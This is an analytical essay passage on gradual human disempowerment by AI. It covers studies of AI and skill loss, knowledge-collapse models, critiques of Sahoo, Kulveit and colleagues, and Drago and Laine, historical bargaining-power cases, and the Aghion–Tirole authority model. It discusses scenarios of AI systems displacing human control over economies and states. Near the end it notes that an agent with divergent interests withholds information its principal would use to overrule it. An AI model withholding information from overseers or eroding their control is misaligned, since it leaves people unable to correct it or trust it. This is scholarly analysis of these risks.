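Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 percent or more, about as well as those without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn, so the trial doesn't show that telling everyone to ask such questions would close the gap.

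*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, does not have this problem, because the researchers assigned the type of AI students used. Nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practiced mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than students without one, but 17 percent worse on an exam taken without AI. Other students used a version that gave hints, which teachers had helped design, rather than answers. They did even better in practice, and the harm on the exam largely disappeared.

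The wider evidence is mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* covers trials with 1,222 people that found harm of about 0.42 standard deviations, a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people that found a gain of 0.27, and another trial that found no difference in knowledge gained.

Some of the variation probably comes from design. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that people who used an AI system built for teaching learned 0.56 standard deviations more than people who used a plain assistant (confidence interval 0.10 to 1.05). The test measured only immediate learning. The system's advantage over a language model set up as a teacher was smaller and could have been zero.

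These results suggest that AI can raise or lower a, the learning rate in the model, and that people have some control over which it does, though their incentives may not favor learning. A school might pay for an assistant that withholds answers, but a company with a deadline usually wants the code, and if it judges its staff by results, it will see no reason to slow them down.

### Teaching, and the expectation of automation

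AI may also change how people learn a job from their colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) collected accounts from 13 junior software developers. In 12 of the accounts, the developers had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write something or which library to use, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and the overall design of the software.

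That could be an improvement, if it leaves the seniors more time for the questions that matter most. But most of the developers also said learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning through reading and trial and error. A senior who never hears the small questions also gets fewer chances to notice that someone has misunderstood something important. Interviews with 13 people cannot show which effect is bigger.

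Employers may not notice the difference either. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) points out that a programmer who uses AI to practice better and one who uses it to avoid practice can produce the same work. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site that does not enforce any restriction on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results were consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who practice with AI and excluding those who use it in place of practice. The study is observational, but it suggests that occasional tests without AI would be an easy way to find out who still understands what they are doing.

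People may also stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Once a task looks likely to be automated, workers have less reason to train for it and companies have less reason to pay for training, so the money goes into AI instead. The resulting shortage of skilled people then makes automation more necessary.

Suppose a course costs $100,000 and raises a graduate's pay by $8,000 a year. Over a 35-year career it brings in $280,000, ignoring interest. A student who expects AI to take over the work after ten years counts on only $80,000 and does something else, whether or not that expectation is correct.

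Kulveit and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing cycle, but a shortage of skilled people can slow it. If AI takes longer than expected to replace them, the few people who did train can ask for high pay, which attracts others. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Pay can have this effect only while people with the skill can still do something that AI cannot, and the effect is slow in occupations that take ten years to learn.

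### Models of knowledge collapse

Economists and other modelers have studied a similar process in society's knowledge as a whole. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), Andrew Peterson models a community whose members can learn from the full range of human knowledge or, more cheaply, from an AI that leaves out rare and unusual ideas. Each person who uses the AI instead narrows what the community knows. In the basic version of the model, a 20 percent discount on the AI leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount.

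People in this model can still pay for the full range of knowledge if they find that rare knowledge is worth it. The sooner they notice its value, the less knowledge they lose, so Peterson's result is about people who are slow to notice.

Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar propose a different mechanism in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). When people work out a problem for themselves, they also add a little to the general knowledge that others use, but nobody pays them for that. If an AI gives good enough advice about each person's own situation, people make less effort and general knowledge stops growing. Above a certain level of accuracy, general knowledge can disappear, although everyone still gets good personal advice. A more accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off than a less accurate one.

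This closely matches the police department, where the course closed because the plans were good. Each person is right to take the advice, so the mechanism doesn't depend on anyone being foolish or short-sighted. It does assume that general knowledge comes from human effort. If AI also does research, the stock of knowledge could keep growing while people's understanding of it shrank, and "collapse" would be the wrong word.

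### The policy myopia argument

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar loop in government. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower dangers. Sahoo argues that it will become the main route to disempowerment once governments use artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

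The causal chain begins when AI systems choose what officials and voters see, favoring whatever provokes the most outrage. Institutions hurry from one crisis to the next and delegate more decisions to AI because human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive. The people who could have made those decisions leave or lose their skills. Eventually nobody can challenge the AI's decisions, although elections continue and officials keep their formal powers.

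The first step in the chain is plausible, because governments neglected prevention long before AI. The step from outrage to delegation is less plausible. An angry public often wants a person to blame, and a minister who responded to a scandal by delegating the matter to AI might soon lose their job. The evidence that delegation destroys skill is mixed, as described above.

Sahoo's mathematical model adds less than it seems to. It tracks human decision-making capacity, C, with the equation

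C′ = C × (1 − δD − α)

where D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, δ is the loss from delegation, and α is a further loss that applies only when people leave their capacity unused. Nothing on the right-hand side can make C rise. People in this model never relearn anything, so a government that keeps delegating even a small fixed share of its decisions ends up with no capacity at all.

Sahoo tests three sets of rates and finds that capacity passes the point of irreversibility after 8 to 12, 15 to 20 or 40 to 50 years. Capacity passes this point in every case because the model has it shrink by a steady percentage, and any amount that does so eventually falls below any threshold. The paper nonetheless treats this as a robust finding. With a learning term, as in the small model above, whether capacity fell below the threshold would depend on the rates.

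The rates are also doubtful. Sahoo supports the claim that unused skills fade by 10 to 20 percent a month by citing an article titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. Sahoo then converts monthly losses of 5 to 20 percent into yearly losses of 8 to 12 percent, although even 5 percent a month compounds to 46 percent a year.

As a historical test, Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007, about 86 percent of the budget, to $92 billion in 2024. But the whole federal budget in 2007 was roughly $2.7 trillion, so $150 billion was between 5 and 6 percent of it. Even if the figures were correct, a fall in spending would not show that officials had lost the ability to plan.

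Sahoo acknowledges that the parameters are uncertain, that one country is not enough and that smooth equations cannot represent sudden political change. Some of the proposals make sense without the model. One is to stop crises from draining the budgets of agencies that work on prevention. Another is to require human deliberation on important decisions, on the grounds that people lose the ability to deliberate if they never use it.

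In Sahoo's account, cost prevents a government past the threshold from recovering, even if ignorance led it there. The government could in theory rebuild its expertise, but the money it would have to spend on people would bring quicker returns if spent on AI.

### Backlash and conflict

All of these loops run in one direction, but societies seldom change that way. Jedlička (2026) makes this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* to Kulveit and colleagues and to a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, arguing that both include only positive feedback, which reinforces a trend, and leave out negative feedback, which would slow it. People in these scenarios watch their own decline without organizing against it.

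History gives reasons to doubt that they would. The Luddites broke machines, and English farm laborers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička expects that people who lose work or autonomy to AI may form movements against it, while those who depend on the industry defend it. The European Union, which has stronger protections for workers, may also adopt AI at a different pace from the United States or China.

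Jedlička describes a possible "social singularity", in which people's expectations of powerful AI change its development before it arrives. A prediction of disempowerment could then help prevent it. Warnings can also change events for the worse, as when a warning about a bank causes a run that would not otherwise have happened.

The objection is partly right about the loop described here. The radiologists and Peterson's model both show negative feedback, and a scenario without any is incomplete. But "only positive feedback" is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and they consider several ways people might use the state or culture to protect themselves. They answer that companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that states with advanced AI might predict unrest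 and stop it before it had any effect. Jedlička mentions the point about unrest but thinks it gets too little attention given how much depends on it.

Jedlička also concedes that suppressed revolts can entrench the existing order for decades, and that the future might follow the gradual path for a long time before any unrest breaks out. Given these concessions, the objection is stronger against the idea that the decline would be smooth than against its possible outcome.

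Another reply is that people rebel against losses they can see, such as losing a job, and a gradual loss of understanding is much harder to notice. In the Turkish experiment, students who used the ordinary chatbot learned less but did not think they had. A movement against AI could win generous payments for displaced workers without changing how reliance on proxies and loss of understanding feed each other.

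In the small model, a backlash would have to speed up learning or slow the system's growth to preserve understanding. With learning at 0.2 and growth at 0.25, U falls toward zero. If protests led schools and employers to raise the learning rate to 0.3, people would still understand about 17 percent of the system. If the protests instead slowed the system's growth to 0.1, people would still understand half. The differences Jedlička describes could matter partly because a country that had gone more slowly could send teachers to one that had not.

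Slowing growth usually means persuading or forcing someone to give up profit. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI by striking for almost five months, which worked because the studios could not yet make films and television series without writers.

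## Gradual disempowerment: influence that rests on being needed

The Hollywood writers could bargain because the studios needed them, regardless of how well the writers understood AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve people in good part because they depend on them, and that AI would end this dependence. They therefore see the danger mainly as a loss of leverage, the bargaining power people have because others need their labor, taxes, consent or service.

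### The six claims

Their argument has six claims, given here in simpler words:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
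4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people become disempowered, possibly to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive.

The second claim distinguishes explicit alignment, which comes from deliberate steering, from implicit alignment, which comes from being needed. In the city with the AI patrol planner, residents steer the police explicitly when they elect a mayor. But the police department also needs their taxes, and it needs officers, who may refuse an order to beat up their neighbors. These needs protect residents implicitly, even in years without an election.

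The argument depends mostly on the third claim. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit alignment matters more than people realize, and that this is "hard to recognize because we have never seen its absence". They don't claim that existing societies are just. States have seized property and committed genocide, but even the worst of them depended on people, who kept some influence over them, and regimes that could not meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

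### The economy

Someone in a rich city can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas have done the work, mostly for their own benefit. The customer can pay for it mainly because the customer also does work that somebody wants. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to show how much both production and consumption depend on people. They put American consumer spending at around 70 percent of GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year. Around 60 percent of GDP pays for labor, a share they describe as remarkably stable for over a century.

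If AI does most of the work, most income no longer goes to workers, so they have less to spend as consumers. Earlier machines didn't have this effect because they took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know which calculations were worth doing. AI can increasingly do both. People can also put less deliberate pressure on companies, because an industry they refuse to work for can run on AI, and a union has little to threaten it with. Companies can also copy an AI system, run it all night, and avoid the minimum wages and payroll contributions required for human staff.

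The early stages might feel like a success. In a simplified model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task, so rising pay would not show that workers were safe. In the milder outcome the paper describes, people stay rich but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford food.

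Of the two figures, consumer spending has barely moved. It ran at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 68 percent of a GDP of roughly $33 trillion, according to *Personal Consumption Expenditures* from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. However, the share is a poor guide to people's influence. It fell from almost 82 percent in 1932 to less than 54 percent in 1942, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, even though the country was then at war and had a greater need for workers and soldiers.

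Labor's share has fallen, though how far depends on the measure. The series that Kulveit and colleagues cite, FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, fell from 60.6 percent in 2020 to 56.8 percent in 2023, the latest year available. By another measure, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since 1929, when the share was 49.5 percent according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*.

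The 49.6 percent figure covers only employee pay, while the series behind the paper's 60 percent also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working, as does Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)*. The ten-point gap therefore doesn't show that labor's share has fallen by that much. The share going to employee pay has fallen 3.4 points since 2021, when it was 53 percent, according to FRED.

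Another measure, labor's share in businesses outside farming, fell from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Most of that fall came long before AI could do office work, since the share was already mostly between 54 and 57 percent from 2010 on. Wages can rise while labor's share falls, as long as profits grow faster, and that could also happen because unions are weaker or large companies face less competition. The figures are consistent with the argument but aren't much evidence for it. They also don't measure who makes the decisions, which is why Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track AI's own share of GDP, separately from labor and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

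An obvious objection is that people would own the AI, so the profits would come back to them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin put this to David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, in August 2025. Duvenaud answered with the example of English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people.

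The precedent is less alarming than it sounds because, by Duvenaud's own account, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms. He also admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep even a small share of a vastly larger economy. The worry is that owners who neither produce nor decide anything depend on others to keep respecting their property.

### Culture

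Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as evolving. Recipes, songs, customs and beliefs spread when people copy them, and harmful ones can spread too. Until now, this harm was limited because a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI could weaken this limit because it can also produce, spread and select ideas.

Their small early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behavior in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company. People did most of the spreading, so Sydney is not yet an example of culture that doesn't need people, but it suggests that a pattern may last partly because AI models reproduce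 it easily.

"Gradual Disempowerment" compares the milder outcome to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists can make more elaborate work and reach more people than ever before, but their cultures have little influence in the states that surround them. Human culture as a whole might similarly flourish while AI systems shape most of what people read, watch and believe.

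### The state, and the comparison with oil

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need is a large part of why states came to educate their citizens and let them vote. Even a dictator needs guards, and guards can disobey. As Duvenaud told Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." An AI police force would not refuse orders out of sympathy, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or content.

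Something like this already exists in what political scientists call "rentier states", countries that rely on income from sources such as oil sales instead of taxing their citizens. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use this income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

The comparison with oil states is the closest thing the argument has to a real-world test, but it is imperfect. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is, so a new source of money need not turn a state against its people if good institutions are there first. But Norway still taxes its citizens, and every oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army. A state that ran on AI might not need them, so it could turn against its people more completely than any oil state has.

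Duvenaud expects unemployment to make matters worse. If 30 or 40 percent of people had no job and had time to block roads, a government might decide it could not survive free protest. Governments today also have to let people move around and do business because the economy depends on it, but they would no longer have that reason for restraint.

### Where comprehension comes in

Incomprehension comes up repeatedly in the body of the paper, but none of the six claims is that people will stop understanding their institutions. The paper's abstract does not mention this, nor does the revised abstract of *Position* (2025), the version that appeared at a machine learning conference that July.

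The table below classifies the loss of comprehension in each of the main passages as a cause or a symptom of lost control, depending on whether restoring comprehension alone would restore control. A third label, aggravation, covers cases in which people lost influence for other reasons and their lack of comprehension makes the loss bigger or harder to fight.

| Passage in *Gradual Disempowerment* | Role | Why |
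|---|---|---|
| The economy grows too complex for people to "make informed economic decisions" or regulate it | Cause for regulators, symptom for people without income | A regulator who understood the economy could act, but understanding it doesn't pay anyone's rent |
| People live like farmed cattle, in "systems they neither comprehend nor influence" | Symptom | Cattle that understood the farm would still be behind the fence |
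| People cannot follow the law or "navigate without AI assistance" | Aggravation | AI already writes and interprets the law, and ignorance also keeps people from using the rights they have left |
| Official review of AI decisions "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition" | Cause | The reviewers still have authority and lack only the ability to judge what they review |
| Citizens find it hard "to understand or critique government decisions" | Aggravation | A state that does not need their cooperation can ignore good criticism as well as bad |
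| AI produces culture that people can't "fully understand" | Symptom | Nobody is making it for a human audience any more |
| The importance of being needed is "hard to recognize" | Aggravation | People are unlikely to defend leverage they don't know they have |

Ignorance causes people to lose influence only where they still hold some formal power, as regulators and reviewers do. To steer institutions, they need to judge results and foresee the effects of a change. Influence that comes from being needed does not depend on such understanding. A barista has leverage over a café without knowing anything about the coffee market. If a machine took the job, studying that market would not restore the leverage.

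A scenario that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, based on the paper shows humans losing control in two ways. Company boards overrule their AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials don't understand the systems running key services well enough to change them. A clear explanation might be all the officials need, but it wouldn't stop investors from selling when a board overrules its AI.

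One of the paper's two proposals about comprehension is to track the complexity of legislation "as a proxy for human comprehensibility". This treats incomprehension as a warning sign, which makes sense even if incomprehension itself does no harm. But the measure is easy to game. A parliament could pass short, clear laws that left all the details to an AI system, and measured complexity would fall while people understood less about the rules they lived under.

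The other proposal is to require AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can navigate law, official procedures and science on their own. This would help only where ignorance is a cause, because regulators and reviewers could do their jobs again. It would not make anyone's labor worth more. A company that accepts only plans its managers can follow would also give up some of the best ones. Kulveit and colleagues say that the more value any limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

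### The argument without ignorance

Suppose that everybody understood every AI system, market and law, completely and at once. Employers would still replace workers when AI was cheaper. The leverage of workers on strike can be written as

leverage = v − a

where v is what the employer earns in a day with the workers, before paying them, and a is what it would earn with the best replacement, after paying for that. The difference is the most the employer would give up per day to have them back. Take a studio that earns $1 million a day with its writers and nothing without them. It would pay up to $1 million a day to end a strike. If AI scripts could bring in $950,000, it would pay no more than $50,000. (The numbers are invented.) Better understanding would help the writers only if it made them more productive, which would raise v.

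The argument about the state doesn't depend on people being ignorant either. Ordinary people in oil-funded autocracies generally know where the government's money comes from. They have little influence because the government doesn't need their taxes, and learning more about the oil economy would not change that. The English aristocrats also lost influence even though they could see industry growing around them.

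Full understanding would still help people act in time. They would know that their leverage was running out and could use it while they had it, perhaps by writing a permanent right to AI profits into their constitutions. The argument therefore doesn't assume ignorance, but people who understood what was happening would have a better chance of avoiding disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues are not confident that people would take that chance. If some countries gave up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies might end up being those whose citizens had the least influence. Others, including Tom Davidson, doubt that people would lose their influence when they lost their jobs.

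### How the three systems weaken one another

States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a healthy system would correct a failing one.

Influence between the systems can harm people as easily as help them. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence legislation and public attitudes, and most of the largest social media sites now belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI. Ignorance does matter here, because the tobacco campaign worked partly by keeping smokers in doubt about the danger.

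Using one social system to correct a problem in another can also shift the burden onto the first. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state pays everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it, which gives the state leverage over them. If the state instead protects people from manipulative AI content, officials gain power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct power over the state might restrain it, but would also make policy more vulnerable to AI's influence on their opinions.

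Finally, the same incentives act on all three systems. Companies want profit, states want to keep up with rivals, and individuals want a patient AI companion, and all of them get what they want by relying less on other people. This point matters more to the argument than the other two, because systems that can harm one another can also correct one another. Kulveit and colleagues note, for example, that a new stigma can cripple an industry by making it hard to recruit. If the economy alone were moving away from human interests, a state and a culture that still needed people might well correct it.

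If, for illustration, each of the three systems had a one-in-ten chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a thousand if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if a single cause brought them all down. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that humanity's resilience has depended on having many parts that do not all fail for the same reason.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and calls culture the entry point of the whole process, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The paper asserts that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, and it cites only a 2014 book chapter to support this. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues does not require any one system to fail first.

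Kulveit has since described how conversations about the argument tend to go. When he says people will lose economic power, someone answers that the state will redistribute the money. When he says the state will need people less, they answer that democratic institutions and cultural values will restrain it. When he turns to culture, they suggest that the government or the market will deal with it. He compares this to a shell game, because each answer relies on a different system from the one under discussion. He grants that each answer is reasonable by itself, and finds the pattern especially common among people who specialize in one of the three fields. He has a related complaint about people who would leave the whole problem to future AI.

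The reply leaves open whether all three systems will fail, but anyone who expects the state to save the economy has to explain, without appealing to the economy or culture, what will keep the state loyal to people once it no longer needs them as taxpayers or soldiers. One possible answer is a constitution that AI officials reliably obey. But people would then be relying on explicit control alone, with no leverage to back it up, and they would have to be able to tell whether the officials were obeying.

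## Whether understanding or bargaining power decides who is in control

A constitution for AI officials protects people only if they can detect violations and act on them. In Christiano's stories, people mostly lose the ability to detect violations, while in the account by Kulveit and colleagues they mostly lose the ability to act. A society that is losing both abilities gives little evidence about which loss matters more, so the most useful cases are groups that had only one.

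### Four groups of people

| | Others needed them | Others could do without them |
|---|---|---|
| They understood their situation | Google employees, 2018: the company gave up a military contract they objected to | The people of Equatorial Guinea: oil money enriches the president's circle, and exposing this has changed little |
| They did not | British coal miners, 1974: the government fell and they got a large raise | Australian welfare recipients, 2015–2019: an automated system billed them for debts they didn't owe |

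Britain's coal miners are the clearest case of bargaining power without understanding. Few of them could have explained the British economy, and economists were arguing about its inflation. But the miners dug the coal that produced most of the country's electricity. When they refused overtime, the government put most businesses on a three-day week. The miners then voted to strike, and the government called an election on the question of who governed Britain, which it lost. The next government raised the miners' pay by about a third.

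In 1984 the miners struck again, for almost a year, and lost. They understood the economy no worse than before, but this time the government had stockpiled coal at the power stations and could burn more oil. In the formula for leverage, v − a, this raised a, the value of the replacement. The comparison is imperfect because the union never held a national ballot and most Nottinghamshire miners kept working. Still, a better understanding of the economy probably wouldn't have won the second strike.

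Voters have similar leverage. Governing parties lost ground in nearly every rich democracy that held a national election in 2024, largely because of inflation that few voters could have explained.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is a series of essays on what happens to ordinary people once AI can do their jobs. It compares Equatorial Guinea with Oman, using figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014, both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and both had rulers who had been in power since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

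Equatorial Guinea's government long treated its oil income as a state secret. In 2004, US Senate investigators published details of accounts at a Washington bank into which oil companies had paid, including some that the president controlled. The president was still in office twenty years later. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers spent generously on their people because they feared a revolt. People can therefore gain leverage from their ability to cause trouble as well as from useful work. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still give people leverage after advanced AI, because a government could detect nearly every plot and use cheap drones against an uprising.

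Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage. They had both understanding and bargaining power, since they knew what such software could do and competitors were eager to hire them. Google let the contract lapse. In 2024, it fired about 50 employees after protests against a contract with Israel. Those protests were much smaller and included sit-ins, so weaker bargaining power may not explain the different outcome. But Drago and Laine suspect that programmers' bargaining power has already weakened as AI has learned to program, and The New Republic argues that AI eliminates such jobs before the people in them can organize. If so, understanding AI does not protect programmers from losing bargaining power because of it.

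The Australian system, known as Robodebt, took people's yearly income, spread it evenly over the year, and billed anyone whose benefits didn't match the result. People with irregular work often couldn't tell how it had calculated the debt. The government didn't need them for anything, and it claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. The scheme collapsed after lawyers showed that the averaging had no legal basis and the government conceded a test case in 2019. Somebody had understood the system and taken it to a court that the government obeyed, even though the recipients had gained no leverage.

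I chose these cases, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs.

Bargaining power can apparently give people control even when they understand little, but understanding without bargaining power seems to help only if some institution, such as a court, can still force the powerful to comply.

### Weber on slaves and experts

The German sociologist Max Weber argued that being needed does not in itself give people power. If it did, he observed in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, slaves would have ruled the societies that lived on their labor. Slave owners needed slaves as much as any factory owner needs workers, but they could use violence to stop slaves from refusing to work.

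People therefore have leverage only when others need them and they can refuse to cooperate. AI could remove that leverage either by doing their work or by making refusal too dangerous. Dependence on people has kept institutions roughly in line with human interests, as Kulveit and colleagues claim, but mainly where people were free to stop cooperating.

Weber thought knowledge mattered more. He wrote that the political master is a dilettante compared with trained officials, whether that master is a parliament, a president, a voting public or an absolute monarch. Officials protect this advantage by keeping what they know secret. His example was Frederick the Great, whose orders to abolish serfdom failed because the Prussian bureaucracy treated them as an amateur's passing ideas.

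Frederick had the legal right to give the orders and an army to enforce them, so the case seems to support the view that understanding decides who is in control. But he also needed the landowning nobles, who supplied his officers and profited from serfdom, so knowing exactly how his officials were evading him might not have helped much.

### A model of formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) turned Weber's point about knowledge into an economic model. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. A board of directors has formal authority over a company, but if it approves whatever the managers propose, the managers have real authority.

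In the model, a principal, such as a board, hires an agent, such as a manager, to look for a project. The possible projects look alike at first, and some would do so much harm that choosing none is better than guessing. Three things can then happen:

- With probability E, the principal learns what each project is worth and picks the best one for her, which is worth B.
- If she learns nothing, the agent may still be informed, with probability e. He proposes his own favorite, and she approves it. On average it is worth α × B to her, where α measures how far their interests agree and is at most 1.
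- If neither learns anything, they do nothing, which is worth zero.

Leaving out the cost of gathering information, the principal can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

Let B be 100 and e be 0.9, and suppose the principal's chance of being informed falls from 0.7 to 0.05:

| | Usually informed (E = 0.7) | Rarely informed (E = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Interests mostly agree (α = 0.8) | 91.6 | 73.4 |
| Interests mostly differ (α = 0.3) | 78.1 | 30.7 |

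The principal keeps her formal authority throughout, but the share of cases in which the agent's proposal decides the matter, (1 − E) × e, rises from 27 to about 86 percent. She loses the same amount of control in both rows, but this leaves her worse off by about 18 in one and 47 in the other, because ignorance harms her most where the agent's interests differ from hers.

These figures assume the agent's effort is fixed. In the full model, he works harder when she interferes less, because she is less likely to overrule him. Suppose his chance of being informed is 0.3 under close supervision and 1 without it. If their interests mostly agree, her expected payoff rises from 77.2 to 81 without close supervision, so she does better by knowing less. If they mostly differ, it falls from 72.7 to 33.5. Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, the best-run organizations always overload the people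 in charge. The prospect of being overruled probably doesn't make an AI system work less hard, so this benefit of ignorance may not apply to AI.

Another of their results probably does. If a subordinate's interests differ enough from the principal's, he does better by withholding information that she would use to overrule him. The principal is then likely to stay ignorant in the cases where ignorance harms her most.

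She also has to know α to decide how closely to check, and the model assumes she does. With AI, often nobody knows whether its interests match its owner's.

### When overruling costs too much

The basic model also assumes that the principal loses nothing by overruling the agent. Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption by supposing that the agent can start a project without approval and that the principal suffers a loss if she stops it later, as when a legislature impeaches a president. The principal then steps in only if she would gain more than she would lose.

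Suppose a person would gain 20 by overruling an AI agent on a minor matter and 100 on a major one. If she also loses 50 whenever she intervenes, she overrules it only on major matters. If years of dependence raise that loss to 150, she never intervenes, even if she is perfectly informed about what she loses by letting each decision stand.

That last step goes beyond their example but uses the same reasoning. The principal can lose real authority because she doesn't know what to change or because changing it would be too disruptive. Comprehension solves only the first problem, so it wouldn't restore control to a city that has no other way to plan its patrols.

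### Why powerful organizations invest in people

Drago and Laine extend the comparison with oil states to companies. They argue that both look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten those in power, for instance by voting them out or rebelling. AI removes the first reason. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

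A common reply is that some jobs will survive because customers want a human, as parents may always prefer human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that although the demand for teachers would remain, the incentive to fund schools would disappear, and parents without wages couldn't pay for teachers themselves.

The historical evidence cited for the role of bargaining power includes the change from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became less concentrated. This happened because rulers needed more people to fight for them, and it did not require anyone to understand metallurgy or government better.

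They also propose that it would be a sign of the curse if other states came to depend on AI companies for revenue about as much as some states depend on oil or mining. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

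Norway and Congo get about the same share of revenue from resources, but their living standards are very different. Norway has a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, while almost three-quarters of Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The share alone is therefore a poor guide to how a state will treat its people. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's better outcome to its older institutions, including a press that monitored officials. This explanation gives comprehension a larger role than their theory does, because a press can hold officials to account only if it can understand what they do.

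If people's security rests on the value of their work, governments could try to keep that work valuable. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask how to direct innovation toward technology that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them. In their model, such steering does more good where the social safety net is less efficient. As technology makes labor less valuable, the benefit of steering grows at first but shrinks past a threshold, and the best policy then moves toward redistribution.

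Redistribution becomes the best policy just as workers lose the bargaining power to demand it. In slides from 2022, the same economists said that one reason to want well-paid jobs is that large-scale redistribution might be politically impossible. Fortune (2026) reports that Stiglitz expects AI to increase both political and economic inequality, which would add to the political obstacles to redistribution.

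A government that tracks only economic results may not notice its people losing leverage. Richard Ngo's *Economic Efficiency Often Undermines Sociopolitical Autonomy* (2026) defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others turn hostile. Ngo argues that economists usually study small changes under normal conditions, while political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. For example, a tyrant who executes a few people a year can control everyone else's daily behavior.

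Ngo's example is American trade with China, which made both countries richer and dependent on each other. But the United States moved so much of its manufacturing abroad that even most of its military supply chains now rely on Chinese production, and China has no comparable weakness. Growth figures didn't show this, because the dependence mattered only if China cut off supplies. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, and restoring the supply became a central American aim in that year's trade talks. American officials had discussed the risk ever since China cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010, so ignorance doesn't explain American dependence very well.

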